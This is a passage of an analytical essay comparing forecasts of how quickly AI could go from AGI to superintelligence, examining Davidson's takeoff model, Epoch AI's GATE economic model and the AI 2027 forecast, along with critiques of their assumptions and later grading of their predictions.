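Davidson's best guess for the time from AGI to superintelligence is less than a year, unless people deliberately slow down. He reached this estimate by judgement. The simulations calculate how fast software and hardware are improving when AGI arrives, but they have no threshold for superintelligence, so they can't produce a distribution for the time between the two.

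The argument's two main premises are that software was already doubling about once a year through human effort, and that AGI would increase the labour going into software research more than tenfold. If progress speeds up in proportion to labour, a tenfold increase gives ten doublings in a year, a factor of 1,024. Davidson also expected the supply of physical compute to be growing very fast by then, because AI would already be helping to design and manufacture chips.

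The first premise doesn't match the simulation, in which Davidson cautiously assumed that software for training AGI had been doubling only every 2.5 years. At that pace, a tenfold speed-up gives four doublings in the first year, a 16-fold improvement.

Davidson supports the second premise by counting researchers. He guessed that 20,000 skilled people were working on AI software and that they took two years to double its efficiency, which is 40,000 years of work. The easier ideas will be gone by the time AGI arrives, so he multiplied this by 100 to get 4 million years of work. Suppose that a developer trains AGI with 10^32 FLOP over four months, then uses a tenth of the same hardware to run AI researchers that each need 10^16 FLOP a second. That is enough for about 100 million of them. Dividing the 4 million years of work among these researchers gives a first doubling in about two weeks, though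 Davidson gives a more cautious figure of about a month.

Software keeps doubling ten times a year only if r, the returns to software research, is exactly 1. For other values, each software doubling in Davidson's model takes 2^(1/r−1) times as long as the one before. The table shows how far software gets in one year if the first doubling takes a tenth of a year.

| Returns to software research (r) | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Improvement in software after one year |
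|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 11 times |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 33 times |
| 1 | 1 | 1,024 times |
| 1.25 | 0.87 | No finite answer: the formula reaches infinity after about nine months |

If the workforce jumped tenfold and then stopped growing, software would improve only 11-fold in the year, even at r = 1. Most of the thousandfold gain therefore comes from better software adding to the AI workforce, rather than from the initial jump.

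The table also assumes that ten times the labour makes research ten times as fast. In the research law with λα = 0.3, the illustrative value used earlier, duplicated work and a fixed supply of experiment compute would reduce that speed-up to a factor of two. A tenfold speed-up would require more than 2,000 times the labour. Davidson's count of 100 million AI researchers exceeds that.

Davidson put the chance that software progress would accelerate on fixed hardware at about 65%. The ImageNet data implied that r was 2.9 for the efficiency of running a trained system. He lowered this to about 1, which made acceleration about as likely as not, because research effort may have grown faster than his data showed, some of the gains might have been one-offs, and returns should worsen before AGI arrives. Including improvements that make AI more capable, as well as more efficient to run, raised his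 estimate of r to 3 and the probability to 85%. He then lowered them to about 2 and 65%, mainly because fixed compute limits experiments. He expected any acceleration to last for two or three orders of magnitude.

Software progress can still be fast while it is slowing. If the quickest doubling takes a week and each one after it takes twice as long as the last, software improves by another factor of 16 over the following 30 weeks.

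It is less clear that such gains would produce superintelligence. A thousandfold increase in effective training compute is only slightly more than Davidson's estimate of the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3. His comparison with brains, though, implies that it would add more than 150 IQ points. He calls that extrapolation heroic, and nobody has tested it above the human range. The under-a-year estimate is plausible if intelligence rises with compute at anything like the rate the brain studies suggest. But if a thousandfold increase improves AI only about as much as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 did, the resulting AI might still not be far better than the best humans at virtually everything.

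### Why Davidson concentrated on the earlier stretch

Davidson thought a sudden takeoff was more likely to begin before AGI than after it. Once AI does all the research, doubling its output can at most halve the time to the next doubling, and the reduction is smaller because ideas become harder to find. Acceleration after AGI is therefore fairly gradual, unless compute or some other input is also growing very quickly.

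The arrival of AGI has no such limit. If AI's output took a year to double just before AGI and a week just after, the doubling time would fall by a factor of 52 in one step. This argument is about how abruptly progress speeds up, so it is compatible with superintelligence arriving soon after AGI. If the first doubling takes a month and each is slightly faster than the last, ten doublings take less than a year.

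The model also leaves out much that could matter after AGI, including the data and training environments that new systems might need and the months it takes to train a new system from scratch, which could delay each round of improvement. Davidson writes in the summary that a limited supply of experiment compute can hold back software research in the model, but he notes in the full report that the simulation omits this bottleneck. He expected superintelligence within a year even with such obstacles, but he didn't calculate how much delay they would cause.

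Other omissions make the simulated economy grow too slowly. General technology improves at a preset rate no matter how many AGIs work on it, so machinery and equipment take many decades to start doubling every year. Davidson expected billions of AGIs to reach that pace much sooner by designing robot factories that could build more of themselves.

### What newer inputs do to the dates

Davidson's inputs describe the AI industry of 2022, when the largest training run he knew of had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. With those inputs, his model gave a median date of 2043 for AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks. The model used a doubling time of 2.5 years for training efficiency, while Davidson and Houlden more recently used six months. Davidson estimated that a more aggressive assumption about software would bring AGI forward by two to five years.

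The training requirement makes a larger difference. Davidson reran the simulations with a median requirement of about 10^31 FLOP in place of 10^36.

| Result | Median requirement of about 10^36 FLOP | Median requirement of about 10^31 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation, 20th percentile | 2033 | 2029 |
| Full automation, median | 2043 | 2034 |
| Full automation, 80th percentile | 2070 | 2044 |
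| Takeoff from 20% to 100%, median | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Takeoff from 20% to 100%, 90th percentile | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |

In a post about the report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he gives his own odds for the lower requirement: about 40% for a takeoff of under a year, 70% for under three years and 90% for under ten.

Using more computation to run a model on each problem also brings the dates forward, because it can make up for a smaller training run. Including this trade-off made Davidson's best-guess date about five years earlier. For a fixed AGI requirement, widening the gap makes takeoff longer but AGI earlier, since AI becomes useful for research sooner and has more time to help.

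An earlier AGI would strengthen some parts of the under-a-year argument but could weaken another, because there might be fewer copies to do AI research. By Davidson's method, the hardware used for a training run of 10^31 FLOP could then run about 10 million AI researchers, but the hardware for a 10^28 FLOP run could run only about 10,000, half the number of people he thought were already doing this work. He warned that if AGI needed less than 10^28 FLOP, there might be too few copies to speed up research much.

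## GATE: growth and AI capability around full automation

GATE calculates the growth rates of investment in AI, which Davidson chose himself. In the model, an imaginary "social planner" divides the world's output each year among consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital such as factories. The planner also divides computing power between training AI systems and running them. By default, the planner knows exactly how AI will develop and tries to make a typical household as well off as possible over the long run, counting well-being 5% less for each year it lies in the future.

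These decisions drive the model's loop from investment to effective compute, automation and output, and back to investment.

### From investment to AI workers

Buying compute in a hurry is expensive, partly because a chip factory takes about two years to build. If the planner adds a fraction x to the world's stock of compute in one year, then under the default settings in *GATE* each unit costs

[(1 + 2x)^4 − 1] / (8x)

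times as much as it would without any rush. Adding half as much again multiplies the cost by almost 4, and doubling the stock multiplies it by 10. Chips also fail or become outdated at a rate of 30% a year, so even keeping the stock constant costs 2.3 times the unhurried price.

Research improves hardware and software efficiency, but only up to a cap. Epoch AI starts hardware at 10^18 operations a year per dollar and caps it at 10^23, five OOMs higher. This cap is based on the theoretical energy efficiency of today's type of chip and electricity at a tenth of its current price. For software, the default cap is four OOMs above the 2025 level. AI software had gained about four OOMs since 2014, and Epoch AI thought another four more likely than not. It considers caps from 2 to 12 OOMs plausible, with the upper end based on a comparison with the human brain. Growth slows on the way to the cap,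 so software's growth rate has halved by the time efficiency reaches a hundred times its 2025 level.

Heat further limits computation to 2 × 10^38 physical operations a year. Even with the most efficient chips that seem possible, that much computation would use energy equal to 1% of what the Earth radiates.

Effective compute then determines which tasks AI can do. By default, AI can do 10% of tasks in 2025, and this share stays constant until compute C reaches about 10^30.6 FLOP. From there to 10^36.5, the rule is

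share of tasks = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log₁₀C − 30.6) / 5.9

Each OOM adds about 15 percentage points, so going from 20% to 100% takes about 5.3 OOMs. Davidson's best guess is four, but GATE's tasks include physical as well as cognitive work.

C is the size of the largest training run, adjusted upwards because an AI can do harder tasks if it spends more computation on each one. GATE assumes that two extra OOMs of computation while running an AI can replace one OOM of training, up to five OOMs for 2.5. A training run of 10^34 effective FLOP is therefore enough for AI to be able to do every task. Even this may be hard to reach. With software at its default cap, it would take 10^30 physical FLOP, and *GATE* cites a finding by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) that delays in moving data could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP.

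The number of AI workers on a task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to match one person. Epoch AI's default requirement ranges from 10^15 operations a year for the easiest task, based on reading printed characters, to 10^24 for the hardest, based on the human brain. With 2025 software, one Nvidia H100 chip could do the easiest task as fast as 30 million people, but it would take about 30 chips to match one person at the hardest.

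That figure applies when the AI has had enough training for the task. If it relies on the maximum extra computation instead, the hardest task takes 100,000 times as many H100s, or about three million per worker. Full automation in GATE therefore means that AI could do every task, but people may still do some because human labor is cheaper.

### From AI workers to output

With the default settings, output Y depends on effective labour E and ordinary capital K:

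Y = A E^0.65 K^0.35

A stands for the general level of technology, which GATE holds constant. Effective labour combines the workers on all tasks:

E = [∫ n_i^ρ di]^(1/ρ)

Here n_i is the number of workers on task i, counting both people and AIs if AI can do the task and only people if it can't. The parameter ρ has the same role as in Davidson's formula, but its default is −0.65 instead of −0.5. Epoch AI took this value from estimates of how easily labour and capital replace each other across whole economies, which are only indirect evidence about tasks.

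As in Davidson's formula, the tasks left to people limit what even unlimited AI workers can add. Effective labour can't exceed

L / (1 − f)^2.54

where L is the number of human workers and f is the share of tasks that AI can do. The exponent is 1 + 1/0.65. This assumes that people move freely to the remaining tasks. If nobody can change tasks, the exponent falls to 1.54. The table shows how far these limits rise from their starting level, when AI can do 10% of tasks.

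| Share of tasks AI can do | Limit on effective labour if workers move freely | Limit if workers cannot change tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| 70% | 16 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 264 | 29 |

Output can rise by the same factors once ordinary capital has caught up, but until then it rises by less. With capital fixed, for example, a 4.4-fold increase in effective labour raises output 2.6-fold.

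These figures show why output can grow very fast well before full automation, but the growth rate also depends on how quickly AI takes on new tasks. Increasing AI's share of tasks from 30% to 40% raises the limit in the middle column by 48%. If output keeps pace with the limit, it grows about 22% a year when the step takes two years, but only 4% when it takes ten. GATE's growth rates therefore depend heavily on how much the planner invests.

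In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praised GATE for taking such bottlenecks seriously, but criticised its use of a single fixed value for ρ. AI that begins by doing routine work for experienced staff might later manage or replace them, so it could make people more valuable at first and less valuable later. Golub thought that accounting for this could change many of the model's qualitative predictions. He also wanted more discussion of new kinds of work that may appear as AI takes over old ones, because GATE's list of tasks never grows. *GATE* acknowledges both limitations. New tasks that only people could do would delay full automation and reduce growth until then.

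### Growth on the way to full automation

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, with GATE's default settings, world output grows by more than 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth becomes explosive, passing 30% a year, when AI can do roughly 50% to 70% of tasks. Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* puts growth during automation at 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year, with the gains arriving over roughly a decade. It adds that even with modest returns to research, the world could build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

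Potlogea and Ho had expected bottlenecks to restrain growth more than they do in GATE. They report that even much lower values of ρ usually don't prevent explosive growth. Those values do greatly reduce the limits in the table, however. At ρ = −5, the lowest value in GATE's range, effective labour could only double by the time AI can do half of all tasks, compared with 4.4-fold growth in the table, and could rise 14-fold by the time AI can do 90%, compared with 264-fold. Strong bottlenecks therefore delay more of the acceleration until AI is close to full automation.

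Epoch AI added three optional frictions to make the results less extreme. The first makes the planner underestimate the benefits of research, since a company that makes a discovery captures only part of its value. The second makes the planner unsure how many tasks AI will ever be able to do. The third prevents people from changing tasks. Potlogea and Ho switched on all three, dividing the perceived value of research spending by ten and having the planner assign a 50% chance that AI would never do more than 30% of tasks. Output then grew 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies at their twentieth-century peak. Growth still became explosive, but only around full automation.

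The assumption about workers is harsher than what is likely to happen, because some people would retrain. The assumption about uncertainty is milder than it looks, because AI in GATE does eventually automate everything. A planner who feared a limit at 30% learns that it doesn't exist as soon as AI passes that point. These runs therefore show how fear of a limit affects investment, but not what would happen if there were one.

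GATE also leaves out obstacles that none of these settings covers. In *On Not Feeling the AGI*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the absence of regulatory, legal and social frictions, which he thinks matter most for what to expect if there is no takeoff. The model also assumes AI can do physical jobs without robots. It counts software with a bricklayer's skills as a bricklayer, so its growth rates are probably too high for any period when robots are scarce.

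Holding general technology constant has the opposite effect. AI in GATE can't discover better materials, medicines or manufacturing methods, although economists have long treated such discoveries as a main way AI could speed up growth. Epoch AI left them out partly because they would often make output infinite in finite time, which the planner's calculations can't handle.

### What happens after the last task

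By default, GATE calculates the planner's decisions over 80 years. If AI can do nearly everything within two decades, most of the simulation comes after full automation, and simulated output and compute keep rising during that period.

Output keeps growing after full automation because investment can then produce labour as well as capital. Before that point, the number of people limits production. Afterwards, the planner can double both AI workers and machinery, which doubles output and the amount available to invest. If the planner invests a constant share of output and technology has stopped improving, growth is steady and exponential. *GATE* describes models that rely only on accumulating labour and capital as often predicting that growth levels off after full automation. Some economists' growth models, which let AI improve general technology, behave differently.

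The steady growth also depends on the default settings, under which land and natural resources have no effect on output. If land and natural resources accounted for a tenth of production, doubling AI workers and machinery would raise output by only 87%, and growth would gradually slow.

Physical compute keeps growing until it approaches the heat limit, which is extremely far away. At that limit, with software efficiency at its default cap of 10,000 times the 2025 level, there would be about 2 × 10^42 effective operations a year. If AI workers were divided equally among all tasks, that would be enough for more than ten billion of them per human worker. Software efficiency keeps rising towards its cap, but more and more slowly. In these years, better software helps only by letting the same chips run more AI workers.

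Epoch AI explains that training is valuable in the model mainly because it increases the share of tasks AI can do, so the compute assigned to training falls to zero once that share reaches 100%. The largest training run then stays the same size, and all new compute goes into running AI workers. In the equations, more training still reduces the compute needed to run the hardest tasks, which is a reason to continue training for a while. This benefit ends when the largest run reaches 10^36.5 effective FLOP, because every task then needs as little compute as the model allows.

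In GATE's later years, the number of AIs therefore keeps growing, but they never become more capable. A thousandfold rise in effective compute would only allow about a thousand times as many AIs, because the model includes only tasks that people can already do. Output growth might pass any threshold even though nothing in the model resembles superintelligence.

Adding a threshold for superintelligence to the compute chart wouldn't solve the problem, because the planner chose that investment path in a world where superhuman ability was worthless. A planner who valued it would keep training and might invest more, which would change the amount of compute. GATE also runs in one-year steps. If Davidson is right that superintelligence would follow AGI in less than a year, the whole transition would fit inside a single step.

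Epoch AI warns that GATE is likely to make poor predictions both near and after full automation. The predictions probably suffer even before full automation because the planner already anticipates that further training will have no value afterward.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the model, was much more critical. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he calls some of its assumptions fatal and "effectively equivalent to ignoring superhuman performance", in speed or quality. He also questions whether GATE allows for AI that could build chip factories much faster, or make chips without them. When he ran the interactive version, even the 95th-percentile scenario was much slower than the takeoff he considered most likely.

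Greenblatt spent about three hours on the review and skimmed parts of the paper, and he wasn't sure whether different settings could bring the model closer to his views. No setting could add superhuman skill, because the share of tasks AI can do can't exceed 100%. His criticism matters most for the period from AGI to superintelligence, and less for GATE's results for an economy in which AI can do 30% or 50% of tasks, unless AI becomes superhuman at research before it can do most other work.

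### Why software cannot take off on its own

A software intelligence explosion can happen only if better AI directly speeds up software research. GATE has no such link, because its research law measures input in dollars, whether they pay for people, AIs or experiments. Better AI helps software research only by making the world richer, which gives the planner more money to spend on that research.

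Extra spending also speeds up research only slightly under GATE's default settings. Research spending has an exponent of λ = 0.14, so doubling spending makes software improve only 10% faster. Making progress ten times as fast would require about 14 million times the spending, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. From GATE's starting figure of $5 billion a year, spending would have to rise to about $70 quadrillion a year, more than 600 times current world output.

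Potlogea and Ho reach a similar conclusion from the other direction. In GATE, software efficiency could rise by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew at rates they call absurd, such as more than 1,000% a year. They therefore say that GATE can't produce a software intelligence explosion as people usually describe it, with AI improving rapidly while the economy barely changes. This follows from how Epoch AI built the model, so it isn't evidence that such an explosion is impossible.

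Epoch AI set λ to 0.14 by starting with an estimate of 0.4 for human researchers, drawn mainly from the history of the chess program Stockfish, and reducing it because extra money buys less than a proportional amount of extra research labour. That reduction makes sense while skilled people are scarce, but less sense once a company can get more researchers by running more copies of an AI. *GATE* suggests changing λ to represent more automated research, and its range extends to 1, where ten times the money buys ten times the speed. Software could then improve very quickly, but the planner's spending would drive the improvement, and the default cap would stop it after four orders of magnitude.

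Epoch AI's published settings also differ on how fast ideas get harder to find. The paper sets the fishing-out exponent at 0.32, while the values in the online documentation imply about 0.11. Once software is a hundred times as efficient as in 2025, the same research spending would improve it at 23% of the original rate under the first value and 60% under the second. The cap then halves both figures. The direction of the result is the same under both values, but the speed of software progress before full automation could differ considerably.

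Greenblatt also notes that GATE doesn't separate compute for research experiments from compute for training and for running AI workers. He thought AI developers were already spending more on research than on either of the other two. Without this distinction, GATE can't show whether a shortage of experiment compute would slow an intelligence explosion, which is one of the main disagreements among models that include experiment compute.

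Potlogea and Ho reply to critics that objections come from both directions. Sceptics say that GATE ignores slow adoption, robots and market power, while some AI researchers say that it ignores AI improving itself. Potlogea and Ho conclude that people should be less confident both that explosive growth is impossible and that it is certain. That is a reasonable conclusion about growth, but errors in opposite directions need not cancel out, and only the objection about AI improving itself concerns superintelligence.

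### The default run and the real economy

In the default run, the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output, and output grows 23% in 2027. Major AI companies spent only about $200 billion on compute in 2024, so matching the planner would have required a more than hundredfold increase in one year. Actual investment came nowhere near that. Although 2027 hasn't begun, Potlogea and Ho already considered 23% growth extremely unlikely. They suggest that the world may be investing too little, but accept that investors may see obstacles that GATE leaves out. The gap discredits the planner's investment as a forecast, along with the default run's dates and any growth rates that depend on compute growing that fast. It doesn't discredit the link between automation and the level of output, which can't be tested until AI can do a much larger share of the world's work.

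## The AI 2027 forecast: human research time divided by AI speed-up

Kokotajlo and Lifland consider a single AI company, whereas GATE simulates the whole economy. They assume the company has a superhuman coder by March 2027, as in the *AI 2027* scenario, and forecast only the time from then to superintelligence.

For each step, AI 2027 takes the time human researchers would need if they gained no new colleagues or chips, and divides it by the progress multiplier. Holding hardware fixed probably makes the estimated times too long, since a real company would keep buying chips.

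### The calculation

| Step | Human-only time | Progress multiplier, start to end | Resulting calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.40 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.30 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

The multiplier rises during each step because the AI keeps improving. Suppose a step needs T years of human work and the multiplier rises exponentially from m to n as the work gets done. After a fraction x of the work, the multiplier is m(n/m)^x. Dividing each small piece of work by the multiplier at that point and adding up the results gives

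time = T(1/m − 1/n) / ln(n/m)

For the first step, this is 4 × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln 5, or 0.40 years. The three steps together take 0.86 years, a little over ten months.

The first step requires only 4 of the 118 human-years of research but takes almost half the calendar time, because AI speeds up research least at the beginning. The last step requires 95 human-years but takes 58 days. Halving every multiplier would double the length of the takeoff.

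A multiplier of 2,000 means that AI makes progress 2,000 times as fast as human researchers would from the same starting point. By then, researchers would have used up the easier ideas and would be making slow progress, so this is not 2,000 times today's pace. The forecast accounts for the growing difficulty of research in its estimates of how long humans alone would take.

### Where the human-only times come from

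The 4-year figure is based on a judgement about what a superhuman coder would still lack. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that it would lack nothing and would already be a superhuman researcher. They give a 25% chance that it would lack skills the company could train with little compute once engineers had built the right training environments, which they guess would take people about two years. Another 30% goes to skills that need more training compute than the company has, so researchers would first have to find more efficient algorithms. The last 30% goes to scientific obstacles, such as an AI that needs too much data to learn. They guess about five years for each of these last two cases, because AI researchers have overcome many similar barriers within the past decade.

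The 19 years comes from a formula that assumes each doubling of cumulative research multiplies the AI's skill by the same factor. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that by the time AI matches the company's median researcher, the field will have done about ten years of research at the 2025 rate. They guess people would need five more years to produce an AI as good as the best researcher, which would make cumulative research 1.5 times as large.

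A superintelligent researcher is, by definition, twice that distance further on a logarithmic scale. Cumulative research must therefore grow by another factor of 1.5², from 15 years to about 34, which takes 19 years. If the guess of five years is replaced by x, the formula becomes

human-only time = (10 + x)[((10 + x)/10)² − 1]

AI 2027 gives an 80% range for x of 1 to 25 years. Putting those values into the formula gives 2.3 and 394 years, almost exactly its published range of 2.3 to 380 years for this step. A modest disagreement about the time needed to get from the median researcher to the best therefore becomes a very large one about the time needed for the next step.

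The central guess implies returns to software research (r) of about 4, twice Davidson's 2022 estimate, which he later lowered to 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland think he puts too little weight on new capabilities. His data mostly measure how much less compute new algorithms need to match an old AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland would also consider how much more compute old algorithms would need to match a new AI, a factor that could be far larger. They note that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without matching the best chess programs. This is a good reason to suspect that efficiency data understate r, but it doesn't show that r is 4. If x is 10, r falls to about 2.3, and the second step needs 60 human-years and takes 0.94 calendar years instead of 0.30.

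For the last step, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that AI must advance 1.5 times as far as it did in the step before. Slightly less than 1 of that 1.5 takes AI from surpassing the best at one company to surpassing the best in the whole field, 0.5 extends its skill to other cognitive work, and the rest allows for worsening returns. Their central guesses give 80 human-years, and a simulation that varies them gives the published median of 95. The size of the jump is an exponent in this formula, so larger jumps raise the estimate steeply. With x at 25 and a jump three times as large as the previous one, people would need almost 800,000 years. The published 80% range runs from 2.4 to 1,000,000 years, though Kokotajlo and Lifland think the top of it is probably too high.

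### Where the multipliers come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but research only five times faster. People would still choose the experiments, and the experiments would still take time to run. They reached the figure by multiplying guesses about what a company could do with almost unlimited coding:

- give all its computing power to the most valuable project at any moment (1.5 to 3 times faster)
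- run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times)
- waste less compute on bugs and failed runs (1.2 to 2 times)
- test more in each experiment (1.1 to 1.5 times)

After a small deduction because copies of one AI share the same blind spots, the product is 5.8. They settled on 5.

The same method gave a speed-up of 417 for a superhuman AI researcher, which Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected because it felt too high. They preferred two estimates that draw on surveys. One begins with human researchers who work 30 times as fast, and so have a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of thought. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median estimate was that they would work at 60% of their usual speed with a tenth of their compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for research at leading companies and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute, which makes the researchers about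 7 times as productive instead of 30. (The formula they cite gives 26%, or nearly 8 times.) They multiplied by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best, then roughly halved the result for lack of diversity, which gave a speed-up of 26.

The other estimate uses a survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They imagined having 30 AI copies of each colleague, working 30 times as fast, and estimated how much this would speed up overall AI progress. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times, with an average of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the average to get the speed-up for software progress alone, then multiplied by the same factor of 2.5 to get 24.

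The agreement between the two results is less impressive than it seems, because both include the factor of 2.5 from the survey of eight friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Survey answers also depend on how the question is asked. When the five employees estimated each source of speed-up separately, the products of their estimates averaged 14 instead of 5. The multiplier for the superhuman coder is also a product of separate estimates.

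Kokotajlo and Lifland raised the speed-up from 25 to 250 by squaring the 3.25-fold gap in experiment selection that the eight friends reported, which gives a factor of about 10. The same reasoning would give a further factor of 18 for the last step, but they cut it to 8 because they expected diminishing returns.

AI 2027 also includes estimates from forecasters at the company FutureSearch. Three of them thought the second step would take people a median of 11.5 years, compared with 19 in the main forecast, but they expected it to take a full calendar year even with AI's help. Those figures imply an average speed-up of about 12, compared with more than 60 in the main forecast.

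### Why the simulated results differ

The calculation above uses a single value for each input. Kokotajlo and Lifland drew the human-only times at random from their ranges and simulated the dates.

| Milestone | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | March 2027 | July 2027 | March 2028 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | May 2027 | November 2027 | 2034 |
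| Superintelligence | June 2027 | April 2028 | After 2100 |

The first step has a simulated median of 0.3 years instead of 0.40 because it takes no time in 15% of runs. This lowers the median human-only time from 4 years to 3.4.

The simulation gives 13 months for the whole takeoff, compared with 10 from the calculation, because the distributions have long upper tails and one slow step is enough to delay superintelligence. For example, if three independent steps are each equally likely to take 1, 4 or 40 months, each has a median of 4 months, and the medians add up to 12. But at least one step takes 40 months in 19 of the 27 possible combinations, so the median total is 45 months.

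The same skew explains the last figure in the table. A million human-years at the final step's multipliers would take about 1,700 calendar years. A company facing a delay of even a decade would buy more chips, so this tail describes software progress on fixed hardware better than it describes when superintelligence would arrive.

The ranges are wide, but they leave out uncertainty about the speed-ups, which is one of the largest. The simulation treats the speed-ups of 5, 25, 250 and 2,000 as known numbers, although the first survey-based estimate of the 25 had a 90% range of 8 to 139. Kokotajlo and Lifland list this among the forecast's limitations, and in December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

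### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, limits how much a process can speed up when only part of it gets faster. If 10% of the work takes as long as before, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast, however fast the rest gets. A 25-fold speed-up therefore requires that no more than 4% of the work stay at its old pace, and a 2,000-fold speed-up requires no more than 0.05%.

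Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, raised this objection in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). Developing AI also involves cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs, and he expected some of these to be hard to automate. He described a forecast that relies on a 2,000-fold speed-up as "pricing to perfection".

Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated a simple version of the argument, in which carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up at all. They argued that an AI that chose much better experiments could still more than double the rate of progress, because researchers would learn more from each one. Amdahl's law limits how quickly a company can finish a fixed list of tasks, but a better researcher would choose different tasks. Newman replied that research has many more than two parts, and that better choices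 can't make up for every bottleneck.

Ryan Greenblatt replied to Newman by pointing to the milestone definitions. A superhuman AI researcher must do the whole job better than people and at 30 times the speed, including any task that would otherwise hold up the rest, so an AI that couldn't yet do some essential task wouldn't have reached the milestone. In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman accepted this and withdrew the objection in its original form. He instead questioned the human-only times, since an AI that must be good at so much may take longer to build.

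The definitions are enough to answer the question for labour but not for experiments, which need compute and time however good the researchers are. Greenblatt agreed that compute could be an important bottleneck, but thought that much better research taste and flawless execution could make the same compute more than 100 times as useful. He estimated that the best employee of an AI company uses compute about ten times as well as the median one, so an AI that exceeded the best employee by twice that gap would use it 100 times as well as the best employee. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the gap between the best and median employee at 3.25 times, which gives only about 10 by the same reasoning. Both estimates extrapolate beyond the human range, where there are no data. Greenblatt also thought that the forecast's multipliers were too high and its human-only times somewhat too long, so on balance he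 expected a somewhat slower takeoff.

A tight limit on the speed-up would lengthen the later steps most. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a standard economic formula in which even unlimited AI labour makes software progress only about 30 times as fast, because compute is fixed. If the multiplier in Kokotajlo and Lifland's calculation stopped rising at 30, the first step would still take 0.40 years, but the second would take 0.7 and the third 3.2, so takeoff would last more than four years instead of ten months.

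Newman later sketched how AI might get past such a limit in Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*. He reaches a 2,500-fold speed-up by assuming that AI chooses experiments ten times as well, learns five times as much from each, avoids bugs that would have ruined half of them, and needs 1/25 as much compute per experiment. The reduction in compute may be especially difficult. Researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were unsure how far small experiments could replace large ones, because some new algorithms work only at large scale.

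Experiments also take time to run, and more compute doesn't necessarily shorten them. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that extra chips let a company run more experiments at once, but some computations within each experiment must still wait for earlier ones. The forecast's last step lasts 58 days, enough for only eight week-long experiments in sequence. Fitting 95 human-years of progress into that time would require either very short experiments or very large gains from each round. Trammell still expects automated research to speed up innovation greatly, partly because AI researchers could become more intelligent as well as more numerous. The forecast also leaves out the time needed to retrain models with new algorithms, but AI Futures Project includes it in its newer model.

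Newman also still doubts that AIs could move quickly from AI research to other fields. Waymo has spent years improving its self-driving cars by watching what goes wrong on real streets. It learned that its idle cars would honk at one another all night only after it rented a parking lot in San Francisco. A takeoff of a few months would leave little time for such discoveries in medicine or business. Lifland answers that the skills needed for long research projects should carry over to other fields, and that an AI with superhuman data efficiency would learn the rest quickly. He concedes that the forecast doesn't justify this thoroughly.

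### What the grading tests

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the forecasters at AI Futures Project put progress on the *AI 2027* scenario's measurable predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. But the best score by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* raised the overall estimate to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures are included and how they are combined.

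These grades cover predictions about 2025 and 2026, the years before takeoff, while the scenario's superhuman coder doesn't arrive until March 2027. Revenue, benchmark scores and chip purchases can show whether AI is approaching that milestone on schedule, but not how many years of human work lie between a superhuman researcher and superintelligence, or whether AI would do that work 25 or 2,000 times faster.

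A slower pace therefore affects when takeoff is expected to start much more directly than how long it lasts. AI Futures Project calculates that at 75% of the scenario's pace, its Automated Coder milestone would arrive in mid-2027. In the February grading, takeoff also lengthened from one year to about a year and a half, on the assumption that progress would stay at 65% of the scenario's pace throughout. But slower growth in revenue or computing power could delay the start without lengthening a takeoff on fixed hardware.

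The graded measure most relevant to takeoff is how much AI speeds up AI research. In August it was well behind the other measures, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's start. By November it appeared to be ahead. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from these estimates that the AI-driven speed-up is five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

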